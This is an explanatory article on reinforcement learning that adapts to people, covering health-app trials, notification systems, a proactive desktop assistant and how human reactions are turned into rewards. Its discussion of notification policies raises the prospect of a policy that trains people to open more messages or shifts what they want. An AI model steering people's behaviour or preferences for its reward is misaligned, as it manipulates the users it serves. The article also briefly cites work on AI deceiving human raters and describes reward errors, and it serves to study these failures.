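# Reinforcement learning that adapts to people: human feedback, its failures and the limits placed on learned behaviour

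## The learning loop and the people in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, for what follows. The system has to discover which actions lead to high rewards, because nobody gives it the correct action. Its best-known early successes came in board games and video games, where the rules are fixed and a score determines who won. It is now also used to choose which notifications reach a phone, shape how chat assistants answer and time the messages in health apps. In those uses, people are part of what the system learns from and acts on.

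*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes the plan for one such app, Oralytics, which encourages people to brush their teeth. Each user gets an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, before the morning and evening brushing, the app either sends a message to the user's phone or sends nothing, for a total of 140 decisions per person over ten weeks. Sending or not sending is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that stands for the person's oral health. The *context* is whatever the app can observe before it acts, such as the time of day and how the person has brushed lately, and the *policy* is the rule that turns a context into an action. As rewards come in, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher rewards in a given context become more likely in that context.

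Textbooks usually speak of the *state* instead of the context. The state includes everything about the present situation, including traces of the past, that affects what happens next. How fed up a person is with the app is part of the state but not the context, because no sensor measures it.

A system that always repeats what has worked best so far never learns about the alternatives, so it has to *explore* by sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks to people with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. Five times a day, the app decides whether to send a suggestion. Its algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over how much a suggestion would help in the present context. The app is more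 likely to send a suggestion when the help is more likely to be worth having. The designers also keep the probability of sending between 10% and 80%, so the algorithm continues to try both options however strongly its estimates favour one. The drawback for participants is that some suggestions will arrive when the algorithm's own estimates favour not sending one.

### Markov decision processes and bandits

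The standard mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability p(s′, r | s, a) of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, so anything in the history that matters has to be in the state already. The system's aim is to maximise the expected *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

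G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With two decisions a day, γ = 0.9 gives a reward 30 days away a weight of 0.9⁶⁰, or under 0.2%. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the weight to about 55%. γ therefore determines how far in the future a bad consequence can be and still count.

A *contextual bandit* is the simpler case. It chooses an action from the current context and models only the immediate reward, ignoring any effect the action may have on later contexts. This amounts to setting γ to zero. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) notes that bandits are nevertheless the most common choice in trials of digital health interventions. Bandits learn faster than algorithms that try to estimate effects far into the future, which need more data before their estimates stabilise. This speed is useful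 because step counts and brushing records are noisy and participants lose interest quickly.

Setting γ = 0 causes a problem for reminders, though, because the best policy is then to send every time. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this for Twitter's push notifications, where the reward is whether the user opens the notification. Any notification sent has some chance of being opened, however slim, while an unsent one has none.

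### A month of reminders

Suppose a reminder to walk adds 100 steps on the first day, and each further daily reminder adds 10% less than the one before because the person is getting used to them, which is called *habituation*. Thirty daily reminders then add about 958 steps over the month. Now suppose that two days without a reminder fully restore the effect. Ten reminders, one every third day, would add 100 steps each, or 1,000 in total, with a third of the interruptions. A bandit would never find this sparser schedule, because on any given day sending a reminder adds more steps than sending none, with a gain of about 5 steps even on the thirtieth day in a row.

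The example depends heavily on recovery. If the effect never came back, resting would not help, and the ten reminders would add only about 651 steps. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) makes an intermediate assumption, that people's sensitivity may partly recover after a period without prompts. The benefit of resting therefore has to be measured for each app, and probably for each person.

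*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports this fading in the first HeartSteps trial, in which 44 adults used the app for six weeks. At up to five moments a day, the app randomly determined whether to send each person a suggestion. At the start, a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by 66%, or 167 steps. Averaged over the whole study, the gain was 14%, or 35 steps on a base of 253, and the statistical evidence for it was borderline (p = 0.06). Because the moments were chosen at random throughout, the decline cannot come from the app choosing worse moments later on. It could come from the messages or from the novelty of the study wearing off, and sending fewer messages helps only if the messages cause the fading. Liao and colleagues found some sign that they do. In the same data, people who had recently received more suggestions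 appeared to respond less to the next one and to walk less afterwards.

For the second version they therefore added a "dosage" variable. At each decision the algorithm multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision, so a suggestion loses half its weight in a little under three days. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much one more suggestion would reduce later activity, and it weighs that loss against the gain over the next half hour. If the loss is set to zero, the algorithm is an ordinary bandit. Oralytics uses a similar shortcut. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes a reward with a cost term for the delayed harm of messages. The algorithm learns from this adjusted reward, but its designers still judge it by the original one.

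Social networks face the same trade-off. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) points out that a notification's effect within a few hours may differ from its effect over a week or longer, since a message that brings someone back today can also lead them to turn notifications off. In a 33-day test on live Twitter users, O'Brien and colleagues tried a policy that plans ahead. In its best setting, it sent 5.8% fewer notifications than the company's existing rule of thumb, while the share opened rose by 8% and daily active users rose by 0.2%.

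This result supports planning ahead, but less strongly than it first seems. Another group of users was sent every notification, up to a daily limit. They received 17% more notifications than under the existing rule and opened a 12% smaller share of them, but daily active users in that group rose by 0.4%, twice the gain of the far-sighted policy. Any effect on how many people kept notifications switched on was too small to detect. The short-sighted policy therefore did better on daily activity over 33 days. The case against it depends on a longer horizon or a reward that penalises interruptions.

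### Who is in the loop

People enter this loop in three roles. They can be part of the environment, with their location, habits and replies among the things the system observes and alters. They can be the source of the reward. And they can bear the consequences, good or bad, of what the system does.

A HeartSteps participant holds all three roles. The participant's day supplies the context, their steps supply the reward, and they get the exercise and the buzzing phone. This is the easy case, because a policy that pesters the participant will lose reward, provided the algorithm looks far enough ahead. In other systems, a person may hold only some of the roles. A paid annotator who rates a chatbot's answers supplies reward and may never use the product. A passenger in a car whose driving policy learns from the owner's corrections may only bear the consequences, since braking that makes the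 passenger sick doesn't reduce the policy's reward unless the owner minds it too. Where a heating system learns from whoever touches the thermostat, a housemate who never touches it contributes no reward, but is part of the environment because the motion sensors register them, and also sits in the cold room. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use a forestry robot as their running example. A bystander is both an obstacle for that robot to steer around and a person it could injure.

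Training changes a policy only through the reward. People who bear the consequences without supplying any reward therefore don't influence what the policy learns, unless a designer writes their interests into the reward or adds a constraint, which is a limit the policy must respect while it maximises reward. HeartSteps has a simple constraint that it sends nothing when the sensors suggest the participant is driving, which protects the participant and everyone else on the road.

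The loop also depends on its designers, who hold none of the three roles. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that the usual picture of reinforcement learning as autonomous overlooks how much people contribute: specialists define the states, actions and reward function, subject experts give feedback during training, and more experts decide whether the result is fit for use. All of this happens before the first end user encounters the system.

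### Where the reward comes from

Paid annotators rate or compare a system's outputs, usually following written instructions. Developers usually train a reward model to predict these ratings and use its score as the reward, rather than feeding each rating to the policy directly. Retzlaff and colleagues describe the training of ChatGPT this way. Annotators can take time to check an answer, but they see it outside the situation in which it would be used, and the consequences of following its advice don't affect them.

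User feedback comes from the people the product serves and may be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, such as opening or ignoring a notification. Users know their own circumstances far better than an annotator could, but they react in a hurry and for reasons of their own, and many do not react at all. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response can reflect disengagement rather than a neutral outcome. An algorithm that drops these cases from its data will learn mainly from the people who still like the app.

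A measured outcome, such as a step count from a wristband, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it does require a sensor, and often none exists for the outcome that matters. LowSalt4Life 2 was a trial of an app meant to help adults under treatment for high blood pressure choose food with less salt. The app could send a reminder when a participant arrived at a restaurant or grocery store. Gonzalez and colleagues explain why the team did not measure food choices directly. Asking participants what they chose would have burdened them and left many gaps, and their answers might not have been truthful. Laboratory measures of sodium could not follow each decision closely enough, and no passive sensor detects a low-salt meal. The team therefore used a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they cared about. The reward was 1 if the participant opened the app within 30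 minutes of arriving and 0 otherwise, since someone who opens it there may well be looking up a low-salt dish.

The team also worked out when the proxy would fail. By the last month, a participant for whom the trial had worked might choose low-salt food out of habit, without opening the app. The reward would then be 0 despite the success, and the algorithm would send fewer reminders than it should. The team accepted this error because people tire of reminders anyway. A company whose goal was app openings would see the same participant as a lost customer.

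Even a sound measurement can be a proxy for the wrong thing. The second version of HeartSteps was designed to raise step counts. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third version instead targets people's feelings about physical activity, because recent evidence ties lasting change more closely to those feelings than to short bouts of walking. The new target is probably closer to what the designers want, but it is harder to observe than steps.

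Commercial systems often add several proxies together. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the notification system of Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. Its reward is user activity minus a weight times the rate at which people switch notifications off, and the operators can change the weight without retraining the system. In an online test, the system raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.28% and cut the switching-off rate by 1.9%. The company decides how much annoyance counts against activity, but the penalty leaves out users who are annoyed by a message and swipe it away without switching notifications off.

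### Why people do not behave like a game board

In chess, the same move in the same position always produces the same new position. The mathematics above requires only that the probability of each outcome stay fixed, but people's responses don't meet even that requirement.

People respond differently, so O'Brien and colleagues sorted Twitter users into six types and estimated the response to notifications separately for each. In LowSalt4Life 2, the team expected only two to four decisions per person per week, far too few to learn about anyone from scratch, so their statistical model combines patterns shared across participants with individual departures from them. People also change, as with the fading effect in HeartSteps and the acquired habits in LowSalt4Life 2, so data from someone's first week may describe their third month badly. The system can't observe all of this change. Liao and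 colleagues count engagement and burden among the things their sensors miss. The same recorded context then leads to different results that the data don't explain, and the Markov assumption fails.

People in turn see only part of what the system does. A user sees the messages that arrive, but not the ones the policy held back or the rule that separates the two. Users therefore react to single messages, although the whole pattern is what needs judging. Switching notifications off is almost the only way they can express a judgment of the pattern, and it comes late. Twitter's own records had a similar gap, since they listed the notifications that were sent but not the times when the system withheld one.

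People also respond to being influenced. O'Brien and colleagues built their model of the user around streaks, meaning how many notifications in a row a person had opened or ignored. People on a streak of openings were more likely to open the next one, so a policy that looks ahead gains by starting such streaks. But someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends shows the same pattern without having been changed by any notification. The team could not separate the two explanations using the records, so they tested several guesses at the causal share on live users. The setting they judged best assumed that a fifth of the pattern was causal.

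A far-sighted policy of this kind can act now to make a person more responsive later, which is why it holds back messages from a tired user. For the same reason, it would favour any message that trains people to open more messages, whether or not they benefit, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that openings are "still not the true objective". It could also favour a preference shift, a change in what the person wants.

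## How a policy adapts to a person's behaviour and circumstances

Before each toothbrushing, Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt to the patient's phone. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm worked in its first trial, from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Each took part for the planned 70 days and 140 decisions. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven people, which left 72 for the analysis.

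### From the toothbrush to the prompt

The algorithm describes a participant's situation with four numbers: whether it is morning (0) or evening (1), how well they brushed over the past week, how often the app prompted them that week, and whether they opened the app the day before (1) or not (0). The weekly averages give recent days more weight, and the algorithm rescales them to run from −1 to 1. A brushing value of −0.7 stands for about 28 seconds of good brushing per session, and 0.1 for about 100 seconds.

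A linear model then predicts the reward with a prompt and without one. The difference between the two predictions is the *advantage* of sending. Each feature contributes its value times a weight, and a constant is added. The weights are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a normal distribution over them, with a mean and a spread for each. The example below is an evening decision for a participant who has brushed for about 28 seconds, has received prompts at 20% of recent decisions and did not open the app yesterday. The weights are invented and are measured in seconds of brushing.

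| Feature | Value now | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Recent brushing | −0.7 | −5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Recent prompts | −0.6 | −4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Opened app yesterday | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Constant | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to an expected advantage of 6.9 seconds. If the errors in the weights are independent, the standard deviation of the advantage is the square root of 3² + (0.7 × 4)² + (0.6 × 4)² + 3², or about 5.6 seconds. The probability that the true advantage is above zero is Φ(6.9 / 5.6) ≈ 0.89, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Standard Thompson sampling sends the prompt with this probability. It does this by drawing one set of weights at random from the distribution and sending the prompt if those weights imply a positive advantage.

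Oralytics uses a smoother version of this rule. It passes each possible advantage through an S-shaped curve and averages the results. A small accidental difference in the data then changes the probability only slightly, so a repeat of the trial would produce a similar policy. With an invented curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and is steepest around zero, the 89% becomes about 71%. Oralytics then sends the prompt with that probability.

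The policy adapts to this person in two ways. First, it responds to changes in their context, even while its weights stay the same. If their brushing improves to 100 seconds and nothing else changes, the expected advantage falls from 6.9 to 2.9 seconds and the standard Thompson probability drops from 89% to 72%. Second, the algorithm learns on Sunday mornings by recalculating the distribution from all the data collected so far. If new data halved the uncertainty but left the expected advantage at 6.9 seconds, the probability would rise from 89% to 99%. The team had to register the algorithm before the trial and didn't want anyone to alter it by hand, so preset fallback rules covered any software failures.

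A lucky run of good brushing after prompts can make the estimated benefit of prompting climb from week to week even when prompting has no effect. To check for this, Trella and colleagues built a simulated version of each of the 72 participants, removed any benefit of prompting in one chosen state, and reran the trial 500 times. They repeated this for 16 states. In the evening state used above, the real estimates rose well above the simulated ones, so the algorithm had probably found a real benefit. It had also found that prompting does not help in the morning for people who brush for about 100 seconds, have had prompts at 45% of decisions and opened the app the day before. For poor brushers in the morning who had received as many prompts but had not opened the app, the estimate climbed as convincingly as in the evening state, but the simulations without any benefit produced the same pattern,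 so the climb was probably noise.

### Learning from everyone or from each person

All participants in Oralytics share one policy. The algorithm estimates a single set of weights from everyone's data, an approach called *full pooling*, so two people in the same recorded state get the same probability of a prompt. The alternative is to learn separate weights for each person from that person's data alone.

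An example with invented figures shows why the team chose pooling. Suppose the benefit of a prompt differs between people with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, while one person's brushing time varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. If half the decisions lead to a prompt, an estimate of one person's benefit from n decisions has a variance of 4 × 40² / n. After all 140 decisions, the typical error is 6.8 seconds. The average benefit across everyone, once estimated precisely, is typically off by only 5 seconds for a given person. The personal estimate becomes more accurate than the average only after 256 decisions, almost two months after that person's trial has ended.

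The best guess combines the two, a method statisticians call *partial pooling*. With these figures, the personal estimate should get about 5% of the weight after the first week and 35% at the end. The hierarchical model in LowSalt4Life 2, the salt-reduction trial, uses partial pooling. In HeartSteps, Liao and colleagues tailor the model more closely to the individual, updating it from each participant's own history and using earlier trial data only as the starting point.

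Trella and colleagues reran their trial in simulation and found an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing with full pooling and 69.4 with separate learning. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the gain of 0.3 seconds is small, and at the 25th percentile of participants the two methods were level within the margin of error. A fully pooled policy also can't adapt to someone who reacts badly to prompts that help most people, unless one of its four features happens to set that person apart, and an average hides this problem.

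Another source of noise in HeartSteps is that the number of steps in a half hour depends much more on whether someone is commuting than on any message. The model predicts ordinary walking from location, temperature, steps in the previous half hour and the day before, and how active the person usually is at that time, but its predictions will still sometimes be wrong. Liao and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors with *action centring*, which replaces the 1 or 0 for "sent" or "not sent" with that number minus the probability of sending. Errors about ordinary walking then tend to cancel out instead of distorting the estimated effect of a message.

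### Charging for the next prompt

HeartSteps and Oralytics both charge a prompt for the later harm it may do, but at different points in the calculation.

HeartSteps sets a higher threshold for sending a suggestion. The probability of sending one equals the probability that its advantage exceeds η, which is an estimate, based on the person's dosage, of how much the suggestion would reduce later activity. The dosage also counts separate messages that urge people to get up after prolonged sitting. Every night the algorithm recalculates η from a deliberately simplified Markov decision process. In the toothbrushing example, a threshold of 5 seconds would lower the probability of a prompt from 89% to Φ((6.9 − 5) / 5.6), or about 63%.

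In Oralytics, the adjusted reward already includes the penalty for sending a prompt. If that penalty were a flat 5 seconds per prompt, the learned advantage would settle 5 seconds lower and the probability would again be 63%, so the two methods give the same result when the penalty is the same. But HeartSteps estimates its penalty during the trial, from sparse data and under strong assumptions, while the Oralytics team tuned theirs beforehand. If people tire of prompts faster than the designers expected, the Oralytics algorithm has no direct way to correct the penalty.

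### Getting the time right

A prompt to brush is useless if it arrives after the person has brushed. At the start of the first Oralytics trial, participants gave their usual morning and evening brushing times for weekdays and weekends, and the app used those times throughout. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 69 participants, the brushing came before the prompt in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days that contained both. (The paper says that prompts were sent at the stated brushing time, whereas Trella and colleagues say they were sent up to an hour before it.) The first algorithm therefore received many rewards that its prompts could not have influenced, which probably made prompting look less useful than it would be at the right moment.

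The remedy is a second learner that predicts when each person will brush. It schedules the prompt at the predicted time minus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation. With a multiple of 1 and a predicted time of 8:00, the prompt comes at 7:30 if the standard deviation is half an hour and at 6:00 if it is two hours. When tested on the first trial's records, this method raised the share of brushings that came within three hours after the scheduled time from 42.5% to 52.4%. A linear model predicted brushing times better than a decision tree or a neural network, which is consistent with the small amount of data per person. For one participant with erratic habits, the learned times did worse than the stated ones.

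Gullapalli and colleagues are now using this method in a randomised trial of Oralytics, apparently the second phase that the team had planned for 2025. Oralytics no longer learns whether to send a prompt. It has a fixed 50% chance of sending one each half-day, and adapts only the timing. Among the first 20 people to finish, by April 20, 2026, 58.8% of brushings came within three hours after the learned time, compared with 48.8% for the times those people had stated. This comparison somewhat favours the learned times, because the app sent prompts at those times and the prompts may have caused some of the brushing. There are no results yet on whether participants brush better.

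### Whether learning beats plain messaging

REINFORCE, a trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Massachusetts, used learning to choose the content of messages. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, randomly assigned 60 people with type 2 diabetes to six months of daily texts or to a control group without them. Electronic pill bottles in both groups recorded when people took their tablets, and the reward was the fraction of the previous day's doses taken. A contextual bandit decided on five factors of each text:

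- whether to frame it neutrally, around the benefits of taking the medicine or around the harms of missing it
- whether to report how many days in the past week the patient had taken their medicine
- whether to mention loved ones
- whether to remind or to inform
- whether to ask a reflective question

The system then picked at random from the messages that matched, out of a library of 128.

Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without, a raw gap of 6.6 percentage points. After adjusting for how the trial assigned patients and for initial differences between the groups, such as education and number of medicines, the gap was 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. This estimate should be treated with caution because the trial had only 60 people and the adjustment doubled the effect. Adherence also varied far more between patients than the team had planned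 for, with a standard deviation of about 30 points instead of 12.5. The texts probably improved adherence, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The result does not show whether the learning helped, because the control group got no motivational texts at all. The gain could have come from daily texting of any kind, and Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the learning from that of the texting. They do point to signs that the algorithm was learning. It moved from warnings about missed doses towards positive messages, and by the end its five factors accounted for over 40% of the daily variation in adherence. But that figure measures how well the factors predict adherence, and a kind of message sent mostly to people who take their tablets anyway will predict adherence without causing any.

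A fair test gives everyone messages and varies only how the system chooses them. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called PEARL, which made this comparison across three groups and added a fourth that received no messages. The trial included 13,463 users of Google's Fitbit app. People in the three messaged groups received one message a day from the same library. The system chose messages at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey of each person's barriers to exercise for another, and with a contextual bandit for the third. The bandit picked one of six themes and sent the message at either 6 am or 3 pm. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours relative to the person's earlier baseline.

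After one month, people whose nudges were chosen by a learned policy were walking 218 more steps a day than those given random nudges and 238 more than those given fixed nudges. Both differences were statistically significant. At two months, the time set in advance for the main analysis, they were still walking 210 more steps a day than people given no nudges, but their leads over the random and fixed groups were no longer significant. That analysis covered 7,711 people, 57% of those enrolled. The evidence therefore favours learned nudges over random or fixed ones in the short run, but it is unclear whether the advantage lasts.

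The result is also hard to interpret because the article contradicts itself on how much the bandit explored. Its formula implies that 70–80% of the learned group's nudges were random, but its comment on the formula implies 20–30%. If the formula is right, the learned group was treated much like the random group, and a policy that used more of what it had learned might have done better.

The survey-based rules did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a single assessment at the start, since people's circumstances change from day to day. The stated brushing times in Oralytics had the same problem.

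*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) compared texts chosen by reinforcement learning, texts chosen at random and plain mood-monitoring messages in 1,121 adults over 60 days. Depression symptoms fell by 25% across the groups, with no significant difference between them. Without the comparison groups, that fall would have looked like evidence that the algorithm worked.

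LowSalt4Life 2 includes such a comparison. For the first two months, everyone in its messaging arm has an 80% chance of getting a reminder on arriving at a restaurant or grocery store. Half then continue with that fixed chance, while the other half switch to a learned policy. Gonzalez and colleagues update the policy only twice for each person, at two and four months, because decisions are rare and refitting the model takes a lot of computation. The trial can show whether learning improves on a fixed chance of a reminder, but only for a policy that adapts slowly.

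### When past responses shape later ones

The dosage variable in HeartSteps counts what the app sent and ignores whether the person did what it suggested. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, argue that both matter: a recommendation can be a burden even to someone who ignores it, and following one can either tire a person or build a habit. They give each patient an engagement level x that changes from day to day:

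xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + c·dₜ + noise

Here u is 1 if the app made a recommendation, and d is 1 if the patient followed it. a sets how much engagement carries over to the next day, b is the effect of receiving a recommendation, and c is the effect of following it. The chance that the patient follows a recommendation rises with x along an S-shaped curve.

Suppose that each recommendation lowers a patient's engagement by 0.3 and following it adds back 0.5. A recommendation then raises engagement on average only if the patient has more than a 60% chance of following it. On a standard logistic curve, a patient with x = 1 has a 73% chance, so asking raises engagement slightly. A patient with x = −1 has a 27% chance, so asking lowers engagement by about 0.17 on average, which makes the next refusal more likely. A policy that looks ahead could offer the second patient something easier, or nothing for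 a few days, even though asking always gives a better chance of a result that day.

Pulick and colleagues tested a planning algorithm on synthetic patients, modelled on data from a study of sitting at work. Short-sighted methods were good enough for some types of patient. Planning helped most in the worst cases, where its shortfall from the best possible policy was between a third and a half of the next-best method's. However, the model assumes that the app can fully observe engagement through daily check-ins that patients never miss. The patients who most need a rest from the app are the least likely to complete them.

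*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the planned ADAPT trial, which cannot rely on that assumption. The trial is scheduled to begin in autumn 2026 and will enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks. Roughly 75 of them will get activity suggestions from a learned policy that aims to make people feel better about being active. The policy will make decisions twice a day from Monday to Saturday, but a survey will measure those feelings only once a week, so twelve decisions will share a single reward, which may be missing.

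The team drew a diagram of the causal links that experts believe exist, with two routes from a suggestion to a person's feelings. On the beneficial route, a suggestion leads to more walking and pleasanter expectations of exercise, and the weekly score improves. On the harmful route, suggestions make the app seem less useful, which lowers the score a week or more later. The signs of this are fewer page views, less wearing of the wristband and unanswered surveys. The algorithm tracks both routes. One variant also splits each weekly reward among the twelve decisions based on what followed each one, such as the steps taken over the next four hours.

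In simulations based on 28 people from an earlier trial, standard versions of the algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Only the variant that split up the weekly reward did better, and only slightly unless the simulated effect of suggestions was large. The team chose this variant for the trial, but 75 people may well be too few to show its advantage if the true effect is modest.

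### Offering help unasked

Like health apps, computer assistants have begun to choose whether to interrupt the user. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, a desktop assistant that decides when to offer help. A language model running on the user's machine reads recent screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions, writes a short note on what the user is doing and probably wants, and ends with a yes or no on whether to step in.

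Coco learns from implicit feedback, counting an offer as a success if the user accepts it and a failure if they dismiss it. Unlike a reward for opened notifications, this feedback favours silence, because an assistant that never makes an offer is never dismissed. A silent assistant also stops collecting evidence. The system therefore searches the record for signs of missed chances, such as a user repeating the same operation, getting stuck or calling on an AI directly. Shao and colleagues concede that these are guesses about what the user would have welcomed.

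The first test used simulated users, played by a language model with four different personalities. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the assistant offers help at most of the moments when it is welcome and makes few unwanted offers. With one small model, learning from users' reactions raised the score from 0.19 to 0.48. Giving the same model a true description of each personality instead produced a score of only 0.39. The adapted assistant also offered help in 25% of the moments when none was needed, up from 5% before adaptation.

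Ten people then used Coco in their everyday work for a week. This version adapted by rewriting its own instructions, which is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. The instructions became more specific over time. On one researcher's computer, for example, Coco was offering help in response to a visible "TODO" by the second day. By the fifth, it offered help only when the user was filling in that item, and stayed silent while they scrolled through the document to check it.

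Over the week, an approximate F1 score for the ten users rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of them had scored zero because Coco made no offer they found helpful. There was no comparison group, so part of the rise could come from changes in the users rather than in Coco. The score counts a missed chance only when someone asks Coco for help directly, so it can also rise because users give up asking.

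## How people's reactions become rewards, and the errors they carry

Coco, the desktop assistant, counts a dismissed offer as a failure, although the user may only have been busy. Every system that learns from people has to convert reactions, such as choosing, thanking, buying, complaining or leaving, into numbers that a learning algorithm can use. Each conversion assumes something about why people react as they do, and the reward is wrong when that assumption is wrong.

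### Choosing between two answers

When annotators pick the better of two outputs, the standard way to turn their choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model, usually a neural network, until the probabilities implied by its scores match the annotators' choices.

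The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between two scores from people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Only gaps matter, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policy, provided that raters see everything and choose as the formula predicts.

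People's choices are less orderly than the model assumes. It allows someone to pick A today and B tomorrow, treating the difference as chance, but it cannot represent circular preferences. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the scores imply that about 84% prefer A to C. If most people actually prefer C to A, no set of scores fits, and the trained model will get at least one of the three comparisons wrong. A rater's mood can also shift choices in ways that are not random. Lang and colleagues concede that the assumption is false in practice and call it optimistic, because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

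### Thumbs, thanks and purchases

A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. Developers can train a classifier to predict the probability that an answer will get a positive reaction, then use that probability as the reward. Meta did this with the Love reactions people gave to chatbot replies.

Reactions expressed in words must be interpreted before they can serve as rewards. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a small language model that classifies a user's reaction as a yes, a no or unclear. It is given the user's request, next move and words, but is not given what the system did. A separate small model worked as a shopping agent in a simulated online store and trained each night on the attempts the classifier had marked as a yes.

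The classifier's second version misclassified politeness as approval. One simulated shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. The agent bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The classifier gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five agents trained with this version learned from such reactions on the first night. Their test scores fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered.

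A third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. A larger classifier would not obviously do better, because the much larger model that labelled the training data classified half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself.

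People also express the same verdict differently, so one user's "fine" may be another's "wonderful". Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, designed an algorithm that infers what a reaction means from the actions it follows. Suppose a system chooses at random among ten actions, only one of which suits the user. If one reaction follows a single action and another follows the other nine, the first is probably approval and the second disapproval, whatever the words. This requires good actions to be in the minority, because with five good and five bad actions the pattern would look the same if approval and disapproval were swapped. The reaction must also depend on whether the action succeeded, not on which action it was, and it must reliably reveal that success, which it doesn't if someone thanks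 a system for a failed task. Learning may also be slow, since halving the theory's upper limit on the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many interactions.

A purchase seems to need less interpretation. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from a shopping assistant run by JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. They kept 7,001 sessions that ended in a purchase and trained a language model to rank the available products. The reward was 1 if the model ranked the purchased product first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if the product was not in the top ten. After training, the model ranked the purchased product first in 41% of test sessions, up from 27%.

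That figure measures how well the model predicts purchases, which customers may later regret. The reward comes only from customers who bought something, so it contains no information about sessions in which nothing suitable appeared. The team also learned from follow-up messages, including those in failed sessions, but discarded cases where the customer changed the subject or abandoned the task. Yet in one of its own examples, the team treated a silent departure as a complete rejection. The customer had asked for clothes with same-day delivery, and the assistant had offered clothes that would arrive the next day.

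### Learning from the next message

A follow-up message can carry more information than a thumbs-down because it may name the fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from such messages without a separate reward model. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible token a probability. Once the user has replied, the method shows the same model the original conversation together with the reply, and calculates how probable each token of the old answer would now be. The learning signal for token i is

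Aᵢ = log [ p(token i | conversation, user's reply) / p(token i | conversation) ]

where both probabilities also take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

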